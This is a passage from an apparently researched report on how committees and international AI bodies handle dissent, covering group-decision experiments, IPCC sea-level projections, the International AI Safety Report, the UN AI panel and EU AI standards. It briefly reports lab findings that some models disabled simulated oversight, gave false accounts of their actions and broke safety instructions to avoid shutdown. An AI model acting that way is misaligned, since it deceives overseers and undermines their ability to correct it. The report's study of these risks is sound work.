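If disagreement helps, a committee that lacks it could appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option whatever they believe. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced a devil's advocate. One likely reason is that a sincere dissenter might be right, so the others have to consider the objection, whereas they can treat an appointed critic's objections as part of a role.

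Other experiments found more benefit from a devil's advocate. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only talked. They also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may shrink when the hidden facts are harder to find. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes a test of whether groups would keep putting money into a failing option. They did so less when their members had really disagreed beforehand and one of them also played devil's advocate. Appointing a critic may therefore work best as a way to get existing disagreement discussed. It can't supply information that no member has. A safety panel with no member who fears loss of control could ask someone to argue for that fear, but the volunteer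 might not know the strongest evidence for it.

### The weak evidence for groupthink

Groupthink is the best-known theory in this field but one of the least well supported. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in 1972 to explain foreign-policy disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that close-knit groups under pressure care so much about staying united that they stop examining their plans critically.

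Janis based his theory on case histories whose outcomes he already knew. People who look back at a disaster are likely to notice the warnings a group ignored, and may overlook equally united groups that decided well. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, says that experiments have given the theory only weak support. Their own experiments did produce poor decisions by combining a sense of group identity with a threat to members' self-esteem, so some of Janis's conditions may matter in combination.

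*Groupthink*, a laboratory test from 1984, had mixed results. Very cohesive groups without good decision procedures tended to do worst, as Janis predicted, but groups of intermediate cohesion did best. The experimenters found this only after redefining their categories of cohesion, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. Groupthink is therefore a plausible but weakly supported explanation of how an AI committee goes wrong. The hidden-profile experiments provide stronger evidence, and the effect they show doesn't depend on members liking each other or feeling under pressure.

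### When a whole field agrees too soon

Committees usually assess research that other people have done, so it also matters whether the wider field has given up on an idea too early. In "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities" (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model borrowed from economics to study this. Simulated scientists choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever they think is better, see their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

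Suppose the established treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 55%, but two researchers know only that the new one cures either 55% or 45%. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that the new treatment is better, so each tries it on ten patients. The first has bad luck and cures three. The second cures five, a result that is equally likely under both possibilities. If they share their results, they have eight cures in twenty, and their confidence in the new treatment falls to about 40%. Both return to the established treatment and collect no more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If they don't share their results, only the first gives up. The second continues and will probably gather enough evidence eventually to convince them both.

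Zollman found that scientific communities agree faster when everyone sees everyone else's results, but settle on the worse option more often than when each scientist hears from only a few others. In a second paper, published in 2010, he gave the example of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize. Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication, because a stubborn minority keeps testing the unpopular option. However, a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree.

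Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in 2017 with "In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?" They ran the model with a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about because there are few scientists, little data and a small difference between the options. Outside that range, more communication is harmless and speeds up learning. The example above shows why. A researcher who starts at 60% and treats ten patients has about a 10% chance of a result bad enough to make them give up on the better treatment. With 1,000 patients, the chance is below 0.1%.

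Scientists in the model get regular feedback on the option they are testing, but nobody can run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe. So although research on catastrophes may look like one of the hard cases because data are scarce, the model fits narrower questions better, such as which of two techniques makes an AI model less likely to deceive its users. The model also concerns the sharing of results, so it isn't a reason for a committee to stop its members from talking. A more sensible lesson would be to keep paying a few people to work on an idea after most of the field has abandoned it, as long as the evidence against it is thin.

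### Sea level and the missing ice

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists write the assessment in long chapters, and governments approve a short summary line by line. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by between 9 and 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. A reader comparing the two upper figures could easily have concluded that scientists had become less worried.

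Ice sheets lose ice both by melting and by flowing into the sea, and the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise left out any further acceleration of that flow. The glaciers behind Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf had sped up after it collapsed in 2002, and glaciers in Greenland were accelerating too. The ice-sheet models of the time couldn't reproduce this behaviour, so the IPCC assumed that the extra flow would continue at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003.

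The heading of the table of projections stated the omission, and the summary explained that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in proportion to warming. Larger increases were possible, it said, but too little was known to give an upper bound. The summary also said that the 2001 range would have been similar if uncertainties had been treated in the same way. So the fall from 88 to 59 centimetres came largely from a change in method.

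In "The Limits of Consensus" (2007), Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who had written for the IPCC, and three colleagues argued that a body seeking consensus often sets aside processes its models can't represent, and that readers then give more weight to the numbers than to the caveats. In their view, consensus had helped convince governments that warming was real, but by 2007 governments had more need of a full account of the uncertainty. They wanted the IPCC to give evidence from observations, past climates and theory as much weight as models. They also suggested asking experts separately for their estimates and publishing an account of where the IPCC's authors had disagreed.

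Other methods gave higher figures. Also in 2007, Stefan Rahmstorf extrapolated from the past relationship between temperature and the rate of sea-level rise, and projected a rise of 50 to 140 centimetres by 2100. It was reasonable to distrust his method because it left out the physics of ice, but the sea-level record it relied on included whatever melting and moving ice had contributed.

It is less clear that the search for agreement caused the omission. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed IPCC authors for a 2012 study of why the 2007 report gave no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. They concluded that new observations had made the experts less certain, but that the choice of authors and their division into writing groups had also made a joint judgement harder. The worry about rapid ice loss therefore lost influence partly because of the evidence, and only the part due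 to how the panel organised its work counts as suppression.

### Least drama

In "Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?", Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer (2013) generalised from cases like this one and argued that climate scientists tend to make predictions that are too mild. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. If that is right, the bias exists before any committee meets, and a different voting rule wouldn't remove it.

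Their evidence is a set of examples, including sea level and Arctic ozone loss. They acknowledged that assessments have also overpredicted some effects, though they thought this happened less often. The IPCC's 2007 report, for example, claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, an exaggeration the IPCC withdrew in 2010. That error came from a poor source and careless review, and it doesn't refute a claim about a general tendency. But establishing the tendency would require comparing a fair sample of past predictions with what happened.

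One such comparison had mixed results. Törnqvist and colleagues reported in 2025 that the IPCC's 1996 report had projected a sea-level rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next three decades, and that the actual rise was about 9. The projected total was very close, but the projection had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by about 2 centimetres, which is the kind of mistake the critics describe. Checking only the total would have hidden most of that mistake.

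### How the panel's range changed

Each range below runs from the lowest figure for the mildest emissions scenario to the highest figure for the most severe. The ranges have different starting dates, which changes the figures by a few centimetres.

| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 | Treatment of faster ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Mostly outside the models, with a broad allowance for uncertainty about ice |
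| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Further acceleration left out |
| 2013 | 28–98 cm | Included, except for a possible collapse of parts of Antarctica |
| 2019 | 29–110 cm | Included, with a larger contribution from Antarctica |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | Included, with a separate warning about poorly understood processes |

In its 2021 report, the IPCC added, with low confidence, that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. This is close to what Oppenheimer and his colleagues had asked for. Readers get a main range and, separately, a more extreme possibility that many of the authors would not have accepted as part of it. The panel had restored most of the missing ice contribution to the range within six years, but took 14 to report the extreme possibility in this way.

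The higher figures don't prove that the 2007 assessment should have included them. Nobody knows yet how high the sea will be in 2100. The assessment was required to review published research, and there was little on the missing process. If it had included a made-up number, critics would have been right to ask where it came from.

A later episode supports their caution. In 2016, DeConto and Pollard projected that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100 under high emissions, partly because tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight. In 2019, Edwards and colleagues showed that the ancient sea levels cited as evidence for cliff collapse could be explained without it, and that projections without it were much lower. If the panel had rushed to raise its main range in 2016, it might have had to lower it again. The panel can avoid this problem by issuing a separate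 low-confidence warning, which it can revise without appearing to change its mind about everything else.

The fairest criticism of the 2007 report is about its presentation. The report disclosed the gap but still printed a range with an upper end of 59 centimetres, and a coastal planner who needed a single number would probably have used that figure. For the most severe case, something like "at least 59, with no known upper limit" would have been clumsier but more informative.

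### What carries over to AI bodies

Hidden-profile experiments have a correct answer, and the experimenters design them so that the unshared facts point to it. A dissenter on a real panel may be wrong, and the expert in the earlier example who put the risk of disaster at 30% may have been. The experiments show that groups are bad at bringing out facts that only one member knows, but they can't show how often a dissenter knows such facts. They also help little with disputes about values, such as whose injuries matter most.

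*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* reports an experiment by Stasser and Stewart in which groups of students tried to solve a murder mystery. Groups identified the culprit more often when they believed the clues were sufficient to prove who did it. Members of an AI panel who see catastrophic risk as a matter of opinion may similarly start negotiating before they have uncovered facts that only some of them know.

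Official committees have advantages over groups of students: they meet for months, take written comments and can ask for documents, which should help with forgotten facts. But the students had no reason to keep secrets, while a committee member who works for an AI company may know about a troubling internal test and be forbidden to mention it. *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, by Toma and Butera, reports an experiment in which competition made people more likely to withhold facts that only they knew. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions*, by Maciejovsky and Budescu, compared discussion groups with markets in which participants traded on the answer. Groups did better than markets when participants' interests were aligned and worse when those interests conflicted, yet participants trusted groups more. A market on human extinction would be useless because nobody could collect the winnings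 if it happened, but a panel could ask its members for private written estimates before they hear each other's.

Climate science gives better evidence about real institutions, though from only one field. The IPCC could revise its range because satellites were measuring the ice and several research groups were improving their models. AI panels have less evidence to check their conclusions against. The International AI Safety Report appears more often than the climate assessments, which should make corrections faster, but the systems it covers also change faster than ice sheets. The climate authors also knew what they were leaving out, because glaciologists had published measurements of the glaciers speeding up. An AI panel can publish a similar warning only if people who have seen the equivalent measurements are able to tell the panel about them.

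## How international AI reports and summits handled disagreement

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, is the closest equivalent AI has to the climate assessments. An interim report appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Each covers the possibility that people will lose control of advanced AI, so readers can compare three descriptions of the same dispute. Disagreement is harder to preserve in summit declarations, because governments have to put their names to them.

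### Who decides what goes into the report

More than 30 writers drafted the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers used the comments "where appropriate". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, has final responsibility for it. Governments have no vote on the text, unlike the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they approve line by line.

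No government can strike out a sentence it dislikes, which removes one cause of dilution. But reviewers have no right of appeal. The published editions contain neither their comments nor the writers' replies, so outsiders can't tell whether a company persuaded the writers to soften a passage. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. By 2026, the reviewers included 18 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and about 30 civil society groups, none of them trade unions.

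The contributors hold a range of views, although sceptics might expect a slanted text because Bengio is one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The writers included Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor, as well as Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had disagreed with each other in print over how much evidence AI policy needs. The group experiments suggest that a mixed team like this will bring out more facts than a like-minded one, although a list of contributors can't show whose arguments prevailed.

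The report also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. This is looser than the joint acceptance Beatty described, because nobody has to accept the whole text. The disclaimer stops readers from treating Narayanan's name as an endorsement of every sentence, but it also means he never has to say which sentences he rejects.

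Only Bengio, as chair, had a signed note in the report, which let him publish his own view quickly and without negotiation. After the writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced striking test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note explaining that the results could have profound implications for AI risks, and that people should read the risk assessments with those results in mind.

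### One dissent from 32 panel members

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a page headed "Differing views". The 32 members of its advisory panel saw a near-final draft and could have any remaining objections noted. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, recorded any. He thought the tone was excessively negative and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to examine the effects of generative AI on education, information and democracy, and considered the lack of anything on human rights assessments a significant omission.

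This dissent was properly recorded, with a name and reasons. It combines a complaint about gloom, which usually comes from sceptics of catastrophic risk, with a request for human rights assessments, which usually comes from AI ethics researchers. But the offer to record dissent covered only the government-nominated panel. The senior advisers, who included Narayanan and Stuart Russell, a leading voice on loss of control, had no equivalent page.

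Neither of the later editions lists such a page in its table of contents. In 2025 the experts instead repeated a sentence from the interim report, that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The sentence is honest, but readers can't learn from it which questions the experts disagree on or who is on each side.

### Three descriptions of losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines "loss of control" as a future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. It describes expert opinion on loss of control differently from the editions before and after it.

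| Edition | Expert opinion | Reasons given for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A "subset of researchers" thinks the risk deserves consideration, but its likelihood is "highly contentious" | Whether capable enough AI agents will arrive in the medium term, and whether safeguards will be ready in time |
| 2025 | Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it modestly likely but severe enough to warrant attention | The evidence is difficult to interpret and extrapolate |
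| 2026 | Some think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to merit attention | Different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them |

The 2024 wording makes the researchers worried about loss of control sound like a small group. That edition mentioned a statement on extinction risk signed by several hundred AI researchers, but noted that it didn't explicitly refer to loss of control. The January 2025 edition cited the same statement and described loss of control as one of the concerns behind it. The 2024 description is more literal, but the 2025 one is probably closer to what many signatories had in mind.

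The 2025 edition gives the fullest account of the range of opinion on loss of control. The 2026 summary no longer presents the experts who think it likely as a separate group, which mildly masks the views of the people who are most worried. Someone who puts the probability at 60% and someone who puts it at 2% could both say that loss of control merits attention, yet they would probably want very different policies.

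The 2026 edition explains the dispute better. Bengio and colleagues report that sceptics expect AI systems never to develop the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. They then review the evidence on each point. In laboratory tests, for example, some models disabled simulated oversight and gave false accounts of what they had done. But models still failed in basic ways and could not operate on their own for as long as a loss of control would require.

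None of the editions names the people on each side in its account of the dispute. The 2026 edition cites six numbered references for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the opposite view, but few ministers will look them up. The 2025 edition quotes "one founding figure in modern machine learning" who believes that humanity should not resist being succeeded by AI. It matters who holds this opinion because it is rare and startling.

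Kapoor thinks that setting out disagreement is useful even when nobody can resolve it. A good practical reason to agree is that a government can fund research on monitoring if it knows that the dispute depends partly on whether monitoring will work, rather than only that opinions vary. By this standard the 2026 edition improves on the 2025 one, although it would have been better still if the writers had kept the third group.

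They also gave no probabilities for loss of control when they described the disagreement. They didn't object to forecasts in general, since they had drawn on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to describe how AI might develop. The published text doesn't show why they left probabilities out. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates may have persuaded them, in which case the people who wanted numbers lost the argument. Or they may have been unable to agree on whose estimates to print, in which case the need for a common text kept the estimates out.

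The chapters on jobs show that a minority view can become more accepted. The interim report said economists considered a dramatic fall in the demand for labour to be "relatively fringe". The 2026 report dropped that label and said some economists predict large falls in wages and employment if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. It traced the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

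This counts against the claim that the first agreed text becomes a baseline that dissenters can't shift. But by then researchers had new employment data to argue about, including studies that found falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. People who fear a catastrophe may not get comparable data in time.

### A missing government and a narrower scope

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce held the United States' seat on the advisory panel for the first two editions. The 2026 panel has nominees from the other 29 countries but none from the United States. When that edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back it.

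The 2026 report's wording makes it easy to miss that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had withdrawn from the panel. The 2025 report described a panel nominated by 30 countries and three international organisations. The 2026 report referred to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate for 29 countries and the same three organisations. If the US government had a scientific objection, the report does not record it, so nobody can answer it. American companies and researchers still took part, so the panel probably lost more political weight than expertise.

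The writers were more open about a second change. They limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote explains that this leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio explained that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a new UN panel would cover the broader concerns. The edition still covers some present harms, such as scams and fake intimate images, but it excludes the main concerns of people focused on discrimination, privacy or the environment.

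Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues had recommended a similar division in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August 2024. They doubted that any single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement about AI's risks. They proposed that the UN run a broad assessment over several years, with governments deeply involved so that they would accept the results, while independent scientists published an annual report on advanced AI. They feared that the annual report would lose speed, focus and independence if one organisation did both.

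Two bodies protect minority concerns better than one, because one can take up a concern that the other sets aside. This partly answers the objection to Bommasani's plan for a single conference to speak for AI science. But each body can also leave an awkward subject to the other, and officials who read only the frontier report may assume that the risks it omits are less serious.

### The UN panel

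The UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity, so the 40 still include two Americans.

In July, the panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. A disclaimer in the preliminary report describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral". As with the Safety Report,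 readers learn that members have reservations but not what they are.

The executive summary doesn't mention that experts disagree about loss of control. The members write that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that models have violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down. Many sceptics could accept both statements and still think a catastrophe implausible. Because the summary leaves out their view, people who read only the summary would think experts more united than the Safety Report shows them to be. The summary doesn't mention extinction either, so people who fear it would find their view diluted into a general warning about "catastrophic outcomes".

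The panel handles other disputes better. In a list of gaps in the evidence, the members explain that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ because economists make different assumptions about how quickly businesses will adopt it and whether it will create new tasks. They also acknowledge that nobody yet understands how much AI increases the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic. But identifying a gap in the evidence doesn't reveal whether the members disagree about it. Some may think the evidence on biological weapons is already strong enough to act on, but the list doesn't show whether any do.

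The members covered much of what the Safety Report had dropped, including the environment, human rights and the poor performance of AI in most languages. In one of their examples, a machine translation into Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" when describing the intravenous treatment patients had received. Some of the dropped subjects therefore moved to another report, but the Safety Report was the one prepared for the New Delhi summit.

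The General Assembly created the panel to cover only civilian matters, which excludes military AI, so a member who considers autonomous weapons the greatest danger can't make that case in the report. The members record this limit in a section on the panel's mandate. No dissent procedure could have removed the limit, because governments set it before the scientists met.

Agreement between the Safety Report and the UN panel is weaker evidence against a dissenting view than it looks, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The panel also cites that report for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma" that governments must either act before the evidence is good or risk acting too late.

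### A consensus about what to research

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a more modest aim than either report. More than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The organisers say they started from the International AI Safety Report and at least 13 existing research agendas. Three of these came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and others from government bodies and academics. Participants commented over several rounds, in writing and in person, and the organisers tried to include the topics they suggested. The organisers aimed for "points of broad consensus".

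The result groups technical problems under three headings: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The participants didn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, because someone who worries about chatbots giving bad medical advice and someone who worries about extinction can both want better tests. Their agreement is close to the incompletely theorised agreements that Stix and Maas recommend.

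The organisers' account of the process explains how topics were included, but it doesn't list any that participants rejected. Readers therefore can't tell a topic that too few people supported from one that nobody proposed. A dissenting researcher might want to know the difference because, as Zollman's model suggests, a neglected topic may be a good one to work on. A short appendix of contested proposals, with the arguments for and against each, would have taken little work.

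The choice of subject also excluded some concerns before the discussion began. MIRI's researchers want a halt because they doubt that anyone can solve the technical problems in time, and a list of technical problems has no place for that view. It also has no place for campaigners' proposals to limit surveillance or employers' power, because those remedies are political. A meeting about research can reasonably stick to research, so this isn't suppression in itself, but it becomes a problem if a government cites the document as the consensus on AI safety as a whole.

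A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, followed in August 2026. Its contributors include people from the Shanghai AI Lab, the EU's AI Office, the British, Japanese and Korean government AI institutes, and India's technology ministry. They also include Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. This unusually wide group probably agreed in large part because the subject was narrow.

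### The letter before Bletchley

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to British prime minister Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a closed event that concentrated on remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They complained that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm.

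The charge of exclusion was partly right. The official list of participants included critics of AI's present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but not the trade unions behind the letter. The unions may have had arguments that the participants hadn't heard, especially about workplaces.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. But the governments focused their follow-up on frontier AI, through the Safety Report and new institutes for testing advanced models, and so diluted these other concerns. Chen warned of something similar when he argued that campaigners against present harms gain little from a mention under the heading of safety.

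### From "Safety" to "Impact"

The summits' names changed along with their declarations, from the AI Safety Summit of 2023 to the AI Seoul Summit, then the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Severe or catastrophic risk | Other priorities | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Human rights, fairness, privacy | Both signed |
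| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers named help with biological or chemical weapons, and systems that evade human oversight | Innovation, inclusivity | Both signed |
| Paris, 2025 | No warning of catastrophe, only praise for the safety work of the earlier summits | Access to AI, jobs, the environment | Neither signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | A general call for secure and trustworthy AI | Access to AI, skills, economic growth | Both signed |

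The warnings became more specific at Seoul, where companies also made safety pledges, then almost disappeared at Paris, although nobody had refuted them in the meantime. The 2025 Safety Report, published just before the Paris summit, told governments that some experts thought loss of control likely. The political statement that followed hardly mentioned this view.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed the statement in Paris, but Britain and the US refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. In his speech there, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain apparently refused because the text did too little about certain dangers, and the US mainly because it distrusted this kind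 of international rule-making.

Refusing to sign is the bluntest way to record dissent, and the refusals in Paris drew more attention than most minority statements do. But the Paris statement lists only its supporters, so readers have to find the objections elsewhere. A short annex in which each government explained its refusal would have shown that the two had largely different reasons.

More than 80 countries, including the US and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose measures are voluntary. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had gone further in a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, praising testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act when a model crosses them. He also wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion. Many of the countries that joined after Bletchley have more reason to worry about being unable to obtain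 AI than about losing control of it, so for them the change of emphasis corrected an earlier exclusion.

The summit declarations probably stopped warning of catastrophe more because of politics than because the number of signatories grew. That number roughly doubled between Bletchley and Paris and then rose again as the warnings weakened, but the US and China had both accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, so a wide range of signatories doesn't rule out a strong warning. The US also changed its government in January 2025, and each host chose its own theme. Either way, the reasons had little to do with the evidence, which makes this the clearest case of suppression among the international texts.

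The US endorsement in New Delhi also shows that countries can sign without agreeing on much. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI outright.

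## How the European AI standards committee handled disagreement

Companies have more reason to care about a European harmonised standard than a summit declaration, which they can ignore without consequences. Following the standard lets a company show that a product complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. JTC 21, the committee that writes these standards, is supposed to reach consensus among experts from companies, universities, trade unions and consumer groups. In October 2025 its parent organisations decided that the process was taking too long.

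### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but leaves many details open. For instance, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the law doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in the details. They gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. The Commission updated its request in 2025, after the law had passed.

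A standard normally goes through four steps:

1. Experts in one of JTC 21's five working groups agree on a draft.
2. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry. Anyone interested can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote on the draft.
3. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a Formal Vote on the resulting text.
4. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

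Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that its method complies. Even after citation, an EU government or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may withdraw the reference.

The Commission's assessment gives some protection against dilution. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said its reviewers use a checklist that asks, among other things, whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce its tests. If JTC 21 settled a dispute by writing that companies "should consider appropriate testing", the draft would probably fail. In February 2025 about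 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the requirements. But as long as a standard satisfies the law, the Commission has no power to interfere with its technical content, so a member who wants more protection than the law requires can't expect its help.

Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire, which engineers can test. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says the AI Act is the first law to use them to protect fundamental rights. This makes disagreement harder to resolve, because no test can establish how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to decide such questions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties,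 a long-time participant in the work, points out that a company could follow every prescribed step for finding bias and still sell a system that discriminates.

### Who votes and who may only comment

Only national standards bodies, such as DIN for Germany and AFNOR for France, can vote in JTC 21. Each has a "mirror committee" of national members who agree on a position, and its delegates must present that position even if they disagree with it. The seven Commission officials registered with JTC 21 have no vote.

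Neither do the four "Annex III organisations", which the EU funds to represent interests that industry might neglect. Small Business Standards represents small companies, ANEC consumers, ECOS the environment and ETUC workers. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year from the EU for all their work on standards, including many unrelated to AI.

Annex III organisations can still influence a draft. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on making the committee more inclusive. An organisation that helps write the first version of a clause may have more effect than one that votes on it two years later. But an Annex III organisation that loses the argument in the working group has to persuade national bodies to vote against the result, because it can't vote itself.

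CEN and CENELEC set the voting thresholds in their Internal Regulations and weight the votes so that large countries count for more. To illustrate how a minority can block a weighted vote, suppose that a draft has to pass two tests, like those that governments use in the EU's Council. At least 55% of the national bodies voting must support it, and their countries must have at least 65% of the total population. If the bodies of all 27 EU countries vote, the results look like this:

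| Bodies voting against | Share of bodies in favour | Share of population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 93% | 66% | Passes |
| Germany, France and Belgium | 89% | 64% | Fails |
| The 13 least populous countries | 52% | 90% | Fails |

Three of the 27 national bodies can stop a draft if two of them are from the largest countries. Thirteen bodies from small countries that together have about a tenth of the population can also stop one.

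A rule like this protects a minority of countries, which may not help a minority viewpoint that is spread across all of them. Suppose one in ten members of every mirror committee thinks a draft does too little about discrimination. They lose the argument in all 27 committees, and the draft passes without a vote against it. If the same people had been concentrated in a few large countries, they could have blocked it. Consumer groups and trade unions tend to be thinly spread, while a multinational company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch.

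### Counting the members

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* is the best-known attempt to find out who sits on JTC 21. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% combined), while 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society.

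The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group launched in March 2025. But in January, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The membership may have changed in between, but the way participants were categorised could also explain most of the difference.

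Corporate Europe Observatory's published categories don't account for 29 of the 143 people. If all 29 worked for public authorities or independently, the groups that the Commission combined would total 65 people, or 45%. If just seven of the 24 consultants had also described themselves as independent, the total would be 72, slightly more than half. Both counts could therefore be roughly right. It matters more whom the consultants work for, but they don't have to disclose that publicly.

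Each method has weaknesses. Some members don't mention the committee online, and Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm the membership of everyone who did. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 people were members, industry's share could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing 57 were. A questionnaire is better because it asks members directly, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. The Commission gave no percentages or response rate, and outsiders can't check the results because they are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login.

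Both counts also include people who may rarely speak. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Taking part requires time and money. Experts typically pay their own travel costs, and one from a non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to the documents. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, agreed that large companies typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups draw on everything they can.

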